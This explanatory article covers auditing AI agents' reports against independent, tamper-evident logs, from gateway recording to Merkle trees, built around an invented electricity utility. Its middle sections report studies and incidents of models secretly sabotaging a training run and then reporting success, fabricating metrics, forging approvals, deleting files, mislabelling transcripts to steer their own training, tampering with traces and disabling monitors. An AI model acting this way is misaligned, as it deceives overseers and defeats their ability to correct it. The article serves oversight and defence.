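# Checking AI-written reports and escalations against tamper-evident logs and raw evidence

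## Why an AI report cannot be checked from its own text

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works through a task in many steps, reading input, calling software tools and using the results to decide what to do next. Companies now give agents work that includes reporting to an overseer, the person or body that is responsible for the agent's work and relies on its reports. Agents write incident reports, sort incoming problems by urgency and summarise a week's activity. They also decide which items the overseer sees. Bringing an item to a human's attention is called an escalation. The items an agent handles without escalating make up the unescalated remainder, which is usually far larger than the set of escalated items.

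The overseer therefore relies on the agent both to choose what the report includes and to word it. That is tolerable only while the agent has no reason to slant the report and makes few mistakes, and neither is safe to assume.

### A week at the utility

An invented electricity company uses an AI agent to handle the 10,000 equipment-fault reports it receives each week from sensors, line crews and customers. The agent closes most of them as routine, escalates 50 to a duty engineer and writes her a one-page summary every Friday. It can also change equipment settings. Three weeks ago it shortened the trip delay on a group of reclosers, the pole-mounted switches that cut power when they sense a fault and restore it moments later. The change was a mistake, because the switches now trip when a branch brushes the line, and 120 of this week's 10,000 reports come from them. Company policy, which the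 agent has read, is to replace the agent if its setting changes cause outages.

News of those reclosers has to pass through five steps before it reaches the engineer: capture, storage, selection, summary and reading.

At capture, a component called the recorder writes events to the log. If it records incoming fault reports but not the agent's own commands, the setting change has no entry anywhere. An entry can also contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database call took place but lacks the query and the data that came back. The utility's equivalent is an entry that reads "settings updated", with no old value, new value or list of switches.

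After capture, entries can still be changed or lost in storage. Anyone who can write to an ordinary database can probably also edit or delete its entries, and that may include the agent. Routine cleanup can also remove evidence. A rule that deletes entries after 14 days would have deleted the entry for the setting change a week ago. The raw record is the events and source material that survive capture and storage intact, before any summary or filter.

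The agent then passes on 50 items and holds back the other 9,950. It might combine the 120 recloser reports into a single ticket, or give them the cause code "vegetation", which sends them to the tree-trimming contractor instead of the engineer. When it summarizes the 50 items and a few totals on one page, it may get a figure wrong or leave out a cause. "Outages rose slightly, mostly because of weather" may be fair for the whole network but misleading about the reclosers. Finally, the engineer reads the page, perhaps in the ten minutes before a shift handover. If she skims past the one odd line, she misses the information, as she would have if the sensor had been offline.

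Now suppose she doesn't learn of the setting change. The agent may have falsely written, "No setting changes contributed to this week's faults." It may have accurately reported that several reclosers tripped repeatedly and that crews reset them all, but left out the delay. Or it may not have escalated any of the 120 reports.

The engineer has some chance of catching the false statement. She cannot refute it from the page, but she can compare it with a crew's complaint, last month's summary or her own sense of the season. The omission is harder to catch because every sentence that remains is true and will pass any check she makes. The issue that the agent never escalated is harder still. The agent chose the 50 items she received, which are 0.5% of the week's total. She could carefully trace all 50 back to the field and find none of the 120, because they are all among the 9,950 items she never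 received.

More careful reading does not get around this. A week in which the agent touched no settings and a week in which it changed the reclosers and kept quiet can end in the same summary, word for word, and nobody can tell two weeks apart from identical text. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, give a formal version for claims of success. Let Φ be 1 if a task succeeded and 0 if it failed, judged either from the agent's final report or from the full history of its run. "Upward deception", a term they adapt from research on how subordinates mislead their superiors, occurs when

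Φ(report, goal) > Φ(run, goal).

The user has only the report, not the evidence needed to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly concludes, on practical grounds, that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

The engineer needs a separate record to compare the summary with. Whether a record is adequate depends on three properties that are easy to confuse. A record has integrity if nobody has altered it, is complete if nothing relevant is missing, and is true if the events it describes happened.

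The utility could have any of these without the others. A log that nobody has altered has integrity, but it is incomplete if it never captured the agent's commands. An unaltered log with every command and every fault report may still carry the false cause code "vegetation" on 120 entries because the agent filled in that field. A complete, accurate record in an editable database may be fine today, but the engineer cannot confirm that.

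Integrity is the property engineers have the best tools for. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. If the engineer keeps her own copy of the hash of Monday's log, she can recompute the hash on Friday and compare the two to see whether the log has changed. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones. Tamper evidence is a weaker and often more realistic guarantee. Someone may still be able to alter the record, but a checker can detect the change, just as a broken seal shows that someone has opened an electricity meter. Nian and colleagues rank records on a four-level scale, from weakest to strongest: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and digitally signed. In a hash-chained record, hashes link the entries, so a change to one breaks the links after it. A digital signature lets an outsider verify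 the record without relying on the system that produced it. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

Hashes cannot reveal an entry that never existed, so completeness must be checked separately. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure does not distinguish a phase of work that never happened from one that happened but left no entry. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but they leave the problem open. They also prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field, and no relevant entry has that field, the record can show neither compliance nor violation. Suppose the utility requires an engineer's approval for every setting change, but its log has no field for approvals. The log could not show whether the agent had permission to change the reclosers' settings,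 however many entries it contained.

### What models do when the truth has a cost

A utility might reasonably ask whether agents misreport often enough to justify the cost of checking their reports. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues give the most detailed case studies in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. They wrote fictional workplaces and placed models from six developers in them as agents, using Petri, an open-source tool in which a second AI model runs the simulation and plays the agent's human colleagues. They then read the transcripts, which record the sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and tool outputs in one run. For scenarios that produced a clear failure, they collected 20 runs per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the outcomes.

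In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent in an AI laboratory. The team plans a training run to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini has objected on the model's behalf, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted its posting rights. Gemini discovers that the training job will load a file from a local cache without checking it against the approved version, so it plants a file of the right shape in which every number is zero. The job runs for three hours and finishes without an error, but removes nothing. Gemini then posts a status summary reporting that the job completed successfully, with no operational errors and a stable training loss, and does not mention the swap.

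This is an omission in a report, and the job's ordinary logs would not have exposed it because they also indicated success. They recorded exit codes but not which file the job had loaded. Comparing that file's hash with the approved file's hash would have shown the difference. In the transcript, Gemini admitted the substitution only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved package and whether the summary had left out any local changes. In another run, Gemini patched the training code, fabricated the metrics the team expected and posted them. The lead caught this by comparing the saved models byte by byte, a check that did not depend on the agent's willingness to answer.

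Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once. Ten other models never intervened covertly in 200 runs, although several often blocked or altered the experiment and told the team. These open interventions are also a problem, but the overseer knows about them.

Deciding whether to escalate an item amounts to labelling it, so another experiment, on how AI judges label transcripts, is relevant here. Lynch and colleagues gave the judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's instruction, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct answer was always no. The prompts differed only in a sentence about how the label would be used. When the prompt said that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train models out of such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label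 in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt attached that consequence to the "compliant" label instead, the figure fell to 3.3%. Claude Mythos Preview went from 85.6% to 16.7%. When the prompt restored the original consequence but explicitly allowed judges to decline, Claude judges still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls. Judges from other developers made far fewer errors, though the transcripts concerned AI welfare and surveillance, which were chosen because Claude models tend to treat them as morally important.

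The motive in these cases was a moral objection. The utility's agent has its own position at stake, and the study covers that motive only with single transcripts, without rates. In one, Gemini, deployed as a cybersecurity agent, reads that an upcoming review may restrict its autonomy. It deploys security procedures without authorisation, forges a manager's name as approver and deletes files after learning that it could lose write access for unauthorised deployments. An agent like that tampers with the stored record as well as the summary.

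The study shows that current models can produce a clean report while hiding a change, but it does not give the utility a rate it can plan with. The researchers were looking for failures and tuned the sabotage scenario largely against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that the scenario did not suit it. Twenty runs is also a very small sample. By the standard formula for a 95% interval, 11 covert cases in 20 are consistent with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and none in 20 with a rate as high as 16%. Gemini said it suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, which is too little data to tell whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

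*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled measurement. It uses 1,532 tasks in two versions, identical except that one adds an inducement: pressure, an incentive, an opportunity (such as weak checking) or a conflict between goals. In one pressure version, an editor warns that a missed deadline means failure and possible replacement. In tasks where the agent had to report what its tools returned, the inducements raised the rate of deceptive runs from 2.2% to 36.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 9.3% to 36.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 23.8% to 80.6% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. In long tasks with running progress reports, the closest match to a weekly summary, the average rate under inducement across nine models was 87%.

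In the tool-reporting tasks, pressure, such as threats, produced the least deception of the four inducements for seven of the nine models, and incentives produced the most for eight. Combining all four on Claude Opus 5 reduced deception from 58.7% to 19.3% and raised outright refusals from 24.2% to 57.0%, perhaps because such a crude set-up is easy to recognise. A real utility's inducements would be less obvious, because they would come from ordinary policy documents and the fact that nobody opens the other 9,950 items. These tasks are also staged, and an AI judge scored them, although it agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 100.

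There is less evidence from outside such tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, excludes evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour. Of its 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception, and five included steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs in any of them, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. That may not remain true. According to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed its own monitor and then denied it to the programmer.

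### Lies and mistakes

Much misreporting needs no motive. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, counts 679 complaints, 10.3% of its collection, in which an agent gave a wrong account of its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported otherwise. Guo and colleagues disabled the file-reading tool in otherwise ordinary tasks, with no threat or reward, and 2025 models failed to mention the problem in 27.5% (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi K2) of cases. It is debatable whether to call that deceit, because their definition requires only that the report make the run look better than it was.

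To tell a lie from a mistake, an investigator has to know what information the agent had. Xu and colleagues make sure the agent receives the relevant facts, such as an explicit error message, so that ignorance cannot explain a false claim. At the utility, the engineer first compares the summary with the log of setting changes and finds a change to the recloser delay that the summary omits. That mismatch would appear whether the agent lied, forgot or never looked, so she then opens the transcript to see what the agent had retrieved. If it never ran the query for the change history, carelessness is the likelier explanation. Carelessness is harder to believe if the agent pulled up that history an hour before it wrote "weather". Its reasoning text may add a clue, though Lynch and colleagues warn that such text may not be a faithful account of why a model acted. The answer affects whether the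 company replaces the agent or rewrites its instructions, but the company can restore the old recloser delay the same afternoon without waiting for it.

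## Recording events outside the agent's control

The engineer at the utility found the change to the recloser delay by comparing the agent's summary with a log of setting changes. That comparison is a useful check only if the agent did not also write the log, because two accounts by the same author can agree even when both are false.

### Five places to record

Suppose the agent restarts a recloser's controller, the small computer that operates the switch. The command starts in the model's output. The software that runs the agent, often called the harness, turns that output into a tool call and sends it to a gateway, a server that forwards such calls to the utility's other systems. Along the way, operating systems start programs and open network connections, and finally the controller restarts. The utility could record the event at any of these points, or it could rely on the agent's own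 notes.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own notes | Plans, reasons and results as the agent describes them | Anything the agent leaves out or gets wrong | The agent |
| Harness | Prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and replies | Events inside a tool or after its reply | The harness's account, which on a local machine is often the agent's account too |
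| Gateway | Every tool call that passes through it, with arguments and reply | Reasoning text; calls that take another route | The gateway's own account |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, network connections | The meaning of a command; events on other machines | The machine's administrator |
| Receiving system (controller, database, mail server) | Commands that arrived and took effect | Blocked attempts; reasons; often the identity of the sender | That system's operator and anyone with administrator rights there |

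The agent's notes contain only its own version of events, though they may explain why it chose a restart over a site visit. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Sahil and colleagues gave agents their own email accounts and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to manipulate them. One researcher insisted that an agent called Ash delete a confidential email, which it had no tool to do. Ash reset its local email program and reported the problem solved. The message was still in the inbox on the mail server, according to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email...*. Anyone who checked the server could have seen that the report was wrong.

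The harness keeps the transcript, including the agent's reasoning. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) divides this material into the methods the agent ran, its reasoning and plans, and the data it exchanged with outside resources. The harness doesn't record what happens inside each tool. If the agent runs a script that sends three restart commands, the harness may log one tool call and one reply. In *Mind the Gap*, Holmwood (2026) examined three places from which a security team can observe coding agents and found that two of them show what should happen, which can differ from what actually happens.

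Companies often collect harness data with tools built for performance monitoring, which may keep only a sample. According to the vendor report *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents*, by Kovrr, this kind of monitoring descends from Dapper, a Google system that kept one trace in 1,024. That is enough to find a slow server, because the slowness recurs. But at that rate, the utility would have only about a 0.3% chance of keeping at least one of three separately traced restarts.

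A gateway captures all three of the script's commands if they can't reach the controllers any other way. The utility can ensure this by giving the controllers' passwords only to the gateway and blocking direct connections from the agent's machine. Unless it does both, the gateway log covers only the calls the agent happens to send through it.

Operating-system and network records are the fallback for detecting such detours. They usually can't show that a connection carried a restart command, but they can show that the agent's machine contacted a controller directly. In a UK AI Security Institute test that went wrong, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer. Scientific American reported that the institute declared a security incident after general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. The data was leaving through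 Tor, an anonymity network, and the team contained the incident within an hour, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine.

The receiving system has the best evidence of what took effect, but its operator decides what to keep, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the agent. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public wikis by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, but one wiki saved only edits of more than 64 characters and another only those of more than 100, so a few pages could not be recovered. The edit history also contained none of the agents' private reasoning. Also, if the agent and the control-room staff share an account, the controller's log will not show which of them sent a restart command.

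For the utility, the gateway and the controllers are the most useful pair of sources, because the gateway records the commands and the controllers record the effects of those commands. The transcript helps explain any difference between the two records.

### Separate write permission

The agent's account must have no permission to change or delete log entries, and the recorder must write under an account whose credentials the agent cannot obtain. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the logs are in an isolated environment that receives events from the agent's side, but the agent cannot read or modify the events already there. Blocking read access also helps, since an agent that knows exactly what the log contains could tailor its report to what the log omits.

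A log in the agent's own workspace fails this rule because the agent can change it without any hacking. The agent needs to create, edit and delete files in that folder to do its work, and that access extends to the log. Marking the log read-only gives little protection, because on Unix-like systems the owner of a file can remove the mark, and anyone who can write to the folder can usually delete the file and replace it. The agent might also delete the log by accident while removing old files to save space. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents running on a local machine can delete or rewrite the traces that investigators rely on.

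Whether spot checks deter an agent also depends on this separation. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model a company that inspects an agent's actions at random, in a working paper summarised in Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. In the model, more inspection deters some violations but gives the remaining violators a stronger reason to hide what they did. Infrequent random checks can still deter every type of agent if evidence survives attempts at concealment, the agent doesn't know in advance which actions the company will inspect, and the penalty is large enough. If the agent can easily erase all the evidence, higher penalties alone cannot guarantee detection. These results are theoretical, and a language model may not respond to penalties as the modelled agents do. But the need for surviving evidence doesn't depend on the agent's psychology,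 because an inspector can't learn what the agent did from an empty log.

An isolated store protects only the entries that have reached it. If the agent's own software sends them, the agent may still be able to send a false entry or leave one out. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) therefore distinguishes self-recording from recording by an independent component, such as a gateway, that signs entries with its own key. Sharif accepts self-recording when nobody has vouched for the agent's identity, but recommends an independent recorder once an outside authority has done so. He argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit anything. This is true only while the agent cannot configure, restart or replace the recorder, so the utility must withhold those permissions too.

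### What an entry must contain

Nian and colleagues work out the contents of a log from the verdict that an auditor needs to reach, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

Here s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding that it complied with or violated a rule, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the guarantee that nobody altered the evidence. These correspond respectively to the dimensions of action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity.

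An action is covered if the log contains any information about it. It is recoverable only if the log has the fields needed to reconstruct its effect. The framework measures the two separately:

- Action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions
- Record fidelity = the average, over covered actions, of needed fields recorded ÷ fields needed

Suppose an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct a restart: the controller, the command, the time, the sender and the result. A log that records only the command and the time for all three restarts has a coverage rate of 1 but a fidelity of 2/5, or 0.4. If the agent's notes describe only one of the three, but in full, their fidelity is 1 and their coverage rate is 1/3. The utility cannot compute the coverage rate from the log alone, because the denominator includes actions that nobody recorded. To estimate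 it, the utility needs a second source, such as the controllers' own logs.

The same action can be routine or a way around a rule, depending on the context. In one of the framework's examples, an agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version and a human has approved the rewrite. If the log contains only the sent email, a reviewer cannot tell whether this happened, whether the first attempt passed, or whether the agent kept rewording until something got through. The log therefore needs separate entries for blocked attempts, retries and approvals.

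The result about missing fields is easy to prove. Let F(π) be the set of fields needed to check a rule π, and let F̂(sᵢ) be the fields that the log holds for a relevant step sᵢ. The log can decide the rule only if

F(π) ⊆ ⋃ F̂(sᵢ),

where the union runs over all the relevant steps. If a required field is absent from every one of them, the inclusion fails and the outcome is ⊥, or undecidable. The same omission affects every other rule that needs the field. If the utility has 20 rules and eight of them refer to a particular controller, a log without controller IDs leaves at least those eight undecidable. At most 60% of the rules remain checkable.

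The proposition assumes a fixed list of required fields, which is a little stricter than practice. For example, the rule "No second restart within ten minutes without approval" needs an approval field only if there was a second restart. The proposition also applies only to rules that a machine can check, so it doesn't cover a rule like "The summary must mention every important cause", whatever the log contains.

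If every log entry omits a field and the information doesn't survive elsewhere, nobody can add it later. The utility should therefore write its rules first and derive the log's fields from them. For responsibility, the framework calls for the whole chain from the component that executed the command back to the person who assigned the task. For permissions, Infosecurity Magazine says a policy layer, rather than the model's own reasoning, should both decide whether to allow an action and record the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval.

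### A draft format for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* offers a ready-made set of fields. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, intends it for the standards track, but it is not a standard. The version of 19 August 2026 expires on 19 February 2027 and may be replaced before then.

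The draft makes 12 fields mandatory in every entry. The table sorts them by the dimensions of Nian and colleagues.

| Dimension | Question about a restart | Mandatory fields | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent send, and what came back? | Entry ID, time, action type, action details, outcome | Arguments and replies appear only as hashes |
| Lifecycle coverage | Was this a first attempt or a retry? | Session ID, ID of the preceding entry, timing relative to the action | Retries have no action type of their own |
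| Policy checkability | Did the restart need approval, and did it get it? | Outcome and timing again | No required field for a human approval or for the rule applied |
| Responsibility attribution | Who ordered it? | Agent ID, agent version, trust level | No required field for the person who assigned the task |
| Evidence integrity | Has anyone changed the entry? | Hash of the preceding entry | Signatures are optional |

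A utility that adopted only the required fields still could not check its rule on approvals. The hashes are an even bigger problem for anyone checking a report. To protect personal data, Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the entries, so the entry for a restart would give only the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. The log would cover the action, but the engineer could not recover from the entry alone which controller was restarted. She could hash the ID of every controller the company owns and look for a match, but this would fail if the arguments included free text she could not guess. The draft allows a company to keep the raw data in a separate system, linked by entry ID, and the utility would have to do that.

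The timing field improves on ordinary logs by showing whether the recorder wrote an entry before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, the draft requires an entry recording the authorisation decision before any action that changes an outside system, and expects another recording the result afterwards. An entry written only after the action may record that a policy check took place, but it cannot prove that the check came first.

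### The cost of recording

Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, their own group's gateway, which checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, they report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, a 95th percentile of 14.7 and a 99th percentile of 23.1. By comparison, a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. If the utility's agent made five tool calls for each of its 10,000 weekly reports, the median delay would add up to about seven minutes a week.

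False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. In a separate test, Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate the utility would get 600 false alarms a week, though its calls may be easier or harder to classify than those in the test. A gateway that records everything and blocks nothing avoids this problem. Short entries, at least, need little storage. Sharif estimates 10 to 20 megabytes a day for 10,000 entries, or up to 7.2 gigabytes a year, excluding the raw data.

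The number of agent systems that keep poor records today is harder to establish. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They treat the count as a proxy for poor auditability, but it is a loose one because a project can have unsafe inputs and an excellent log. Raw counts can also be very noisy. The group's scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, produced 680 raw findings, and automated triage classed 615 as likely false positives. The scans, the timings and the framework all come from the same group, which acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen its case.

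### One restart or three

On Tuesday the agent reports, "Restarted controller R-17 once after a communication fault." The gateway log contains three restart commands for R-17 in just over two minutes. The engineer can't yet conclude that the report is false, because the gateway records the commands it forwards, and some may have had no effect. She fetches R-17's own event log, which shows three start-ups.

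The times don't match at first. She compares the two clocks and finds that R-17's is 40 seconds behind the gateway's, so she adds 40 seconds to each start-up time.

| Command at the gateway | Reply | Start-up by R-17's clock | Start-up, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | None (timeout) | 14:01:33 | 14:02:13 |
| 14:03:12 | None (timeout) | 14:02:35 | 14:03:15 |
| 14:04:15 | Success | 14:03:38 | 14:04:18 |

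Each command now has one start-up three seconds after it. Without the correction, she might have paired the 14:02:10 command with the 14:02:35 start-up and the 14:03:12 command with the one at 14:03:38. That would have left an unexplained restart before any command and a final command that seemed to have no effect. If the gateway and the controller had both stored the same request number for each command, she could have matched the records without correcting the clock times.

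So there were three restarts, and the report is wrong. The transcript shows that the agent received two timeouts and one success, so it probably counted only the success. All three commands were in its transcript, but it left two out of the report. If the harness had retried automatically, the transcript might have contained only one call and one reply, and the agent would have had no record of the others.

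A single start-up would have meant that two commands failed. "Once" would then be accurate as a count of restarts but would leave out the failed attempts. Four start-ups would have meant that at least one restart happened without a command through the gateway. A power cut or a technician at the control panel could explain that, but she would also need to rule out an agent with its own route to the controller.

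The utility can run this matching automatically every night. The program should look for matches in both directions and list each entry that has none. Comparing totals is not enough, because one missing entry on each side leaves the totals equal.

All of this assumes that the two records are independent, meaning that neither derives from the other and no single fault or account can corrupt both. If the gateway filled in the controller's event log, agreement between the two records would prove nothing. Sharif recommends keeping one copy of the log for everyday searches and an append-only copy under someone else's control, then comparing them hourly or daily. This detects loss or alteration after capture, but not a restart that the recorder never captured, because both copies come from the same recorder.

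### When the recorder fails

The gateway's recorder will eventually crash or fill its disk, so the utility must decide beforehand whether the agent then stops or continues unrecorded. Stopping avoids a gap in the record but interrupts a service that receives about 60 fault reports an hour, some of which may concern live wires on the ground. Continuing leaves a period for which nobody can properly check the agent's reports. It also gives the agent, or an intruder, a reason to crash the recorder.

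The better choice depends on the action. Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent that summarises public documents needs less recording than one that can move money or change production systems, and the same reasoning applies to different actions by a single agent. The utility can let its agent keep reading and sorting fault reports while the gateway refuses restarts and setting changes. The duty engineer can issue any urgent commands herself. She may later want to check the agent's decisions to close reports without escalation, so the ticket system can hold those closures as provisional and have the agent sort the reports again when the recorder is back.

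After several cases in which agents launched workloads that ran unmonitored, OpenAI plans to require a safety case for how each category of workload is monitored and to automatically terminate any that fall short, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

These arrangements work only if someone notices when the recorder fails, and a failed recorder leaves the same gap in the log as a period with no events. The recorder can write a short entry every minute even when nothing happens, and another machine can sound an alarm if the entries stop. Sending a harmless test command every hour checks more of the path, because the command should appear in both the gateway log and the controller's log.

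The gateway should also write its entry before it forwards a command, and forward nothing if the write fails. A crash partway through then leaves an authorisation with no result, so the engineer knows to check the controller to find out what happened. Sharif requires an entry documenting the gap once recording resumes and, for high-risk systems, an alert to the operator within an hour of a break in the chain. The engineer can fill in part of the missing period from the controllers' logs, and Friday's summary should state when the gap began and ended. Any entries she reconstructs need a separate label, because she wrote them after the event and from a different source.

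## Making changes to the record detectable

The agent has no access to the gateway log, but an administrator of the log server can edit it, as can an intruder with a stolen password. The utility itself may be tempted to alter it before a regulator's inquiry. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), agent systems typically keep an unprotected JSON log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. Linux can mark a file append-only, but an administrator can remove the mark, so the utility also needs its log to be tamper-evident.

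### Hash chains

Take eight consecutive entries in the gateway log from the day the agent changed the reclosers. Entry 5 is the command that shortened the trip delay. In a hash chain, the recorder computes a value for each entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and C₀ is a fixed starting value. If an administrator edits entry 5 to show the old delay, C₅ no longer matches the entry. If he also replaces C₅, C₆ no longer matches.

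But H is a public function that needs no secret, so he can delete entry 5, move entries 6, 7 and 8 up one place and compute new values for all three. The result is a valid chain of seven entries. Even for a log of 50,000 entries, a computer could probably do this in less than a second. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package for agents, gives the example of an operator who deletes the entries from an embarrassing Tuesday and re-seals the rest.

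This trick fails in the setting for which *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed linked hashes. Haber and Stornetta wanted a digital equivalent of the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an idea later. A client sends the hash of a document to a time-stamping service, which returns a signed certificate containing a serial number, the time and data from the preceding certificate. The service cannot insert a back-dated document into the existing sequence, because other clients already hold the neighbouring certificates. It could only fabricate a run of certificates long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it. The utility's chain has no such clients. One company holds every value, so nobody else has a record that would contradict a fabricated chain.

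A single outside copy, such as C₈ in the engineer's own notes, would expose the seven-entry chain. But to check one entry this way, she has to work through every entry after it. According to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), checking a random event in a log of 80 million events takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB.

### Merkle trees

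A Merkle tree lets a reviewer check one entry without reading the others. The recorder hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains.

| Level | Hashes in an eight-entry log |
|---|---|
| Root | h₁₋₈ |
| Halves | h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈ |
| Pairs | h₁₋₂, h₃₋₄, h₅₋₆, h₇₋₈ |
| Single entries | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆, h₇, h₈ |

For example, h₅₋₆ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆). If someone alters entry 5, only four of the 15 hashes change: h₅, h₅₋₆, h₅₋₈ and the root.

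Suppose the engineer has kept the root and wants to check entry 5. The log server sends her the entry and three hashes: h₆, h₇₋₈ and h₁₋₄. She then takes four steps:

1. Hash entry 5 to get h₅.
2. Combine h₅ with h₆ to get h₅₋₆.
3. Combine h₅₋₆ with h₇₋₈ to get h₅₋₈.
4. Combine h₁₋₄ with h₅₋₈ and compare the result with the root she kept.

The three hashes are an inclusion proof, which shows that a particular entry is in the log. She doesn't need to see the other seven entries. To pass off an altered entry, the server would have to find different data that produce the same root, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

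Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. With 32-byte hashes, a proof needs at most 14 hashes (448 bytes) for 10,000 entries and 30 hashes (960 bytes) for a billion. For the log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a complete proof of about 3,100 bytes. It added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it would log a week of 50,000 tool calls in about half a minute.

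A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains the earlier version unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Say the engineer kept the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The old root was H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₆). The server sends her h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈. She combines h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₆ to recompute the old root, then uses all three to recompute the new one. If both match, the first six entries have not changed. The IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) uses the terms "inclusion proof" and "consistency proof", while Crosby and Wallach use "membership proof" and "incremental proof".

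Their design can also prove that a list is complete, which helps catch reports that leave things out. The recorder flags every setting change, and each hash higher in the tree also covers a flag that is on if any entry beneath it is flagged. When the engineer asks for all setting changes among the eight entries, the server returns entry 5 and the same three hashes as before, each with its flag off. That proves the other seven entries contain no flagged change. If each hash instead covered the largest number of customers cut off by any fault beneath it, she could ask for every fault that cut off more than 500. The proof covers only the flags and figures in the log, so the recorder has to set them, not the agent.

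### Log heads and witnesses

The engineer's copy of the root is weak evidence against the company, because the company could claim that she made it up. A log head, which contains the root and the number of entries in the log, solves this because the log's operator signs it.

Every hour, the utility's log server could send a witness a new head and a consistency proof. The witness checks the signature, confirms that the new version of the log extends the last one it accepted, stores the head and returns a signed receipt. It does not need the entries, so confidential fault reports can stay inside the company. At 50,000 tool calls a week, about 300 new entries accumulate between heads. An administrator who wants to remove an entry has at most an hour before a head covers it.

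The choice of witness depends on whom the reader suspects. If the engineer suspects only the agent, she can use her own computer, provided the agent can't reach it. A regulator who suspects the company needs a witness that the company can't influence. Help Net Security likewise says that a witness a vendor runs itself proves nothing to the vendor's customer.

Haber and Stornetta also proposed a way to stop the operator from choosing friendly witnesses. The document's hash seeds a pseudorandom choice of k members of a large group, and all k must sign. If a fraction ε of the members is corrupt, a forger needs about ε⁻ᵏ attempts to find a document whose witnesses are all corrupt. With 10% of members corrupt and ten signatures required, that is ten billion attempts. The scheme needs enough members who respond promptly, which a single utility would struggle to find.

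Certificate Transparency is the best-known large deployment of Merkle-tree logs. Websites identify themselves with digital certificates, and major browsers now expect these to appear in public logs, where a bank, for instance, can look for certificates that someone else obtained in its name. Whoever submits a certificate receives a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to including it. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence that the log is not operating correctly. The utility could copy this by sending line crews a signed receipt for every fault report. If a report later vanished from the log, the crew could use the receipt to prove that it had been accepted.

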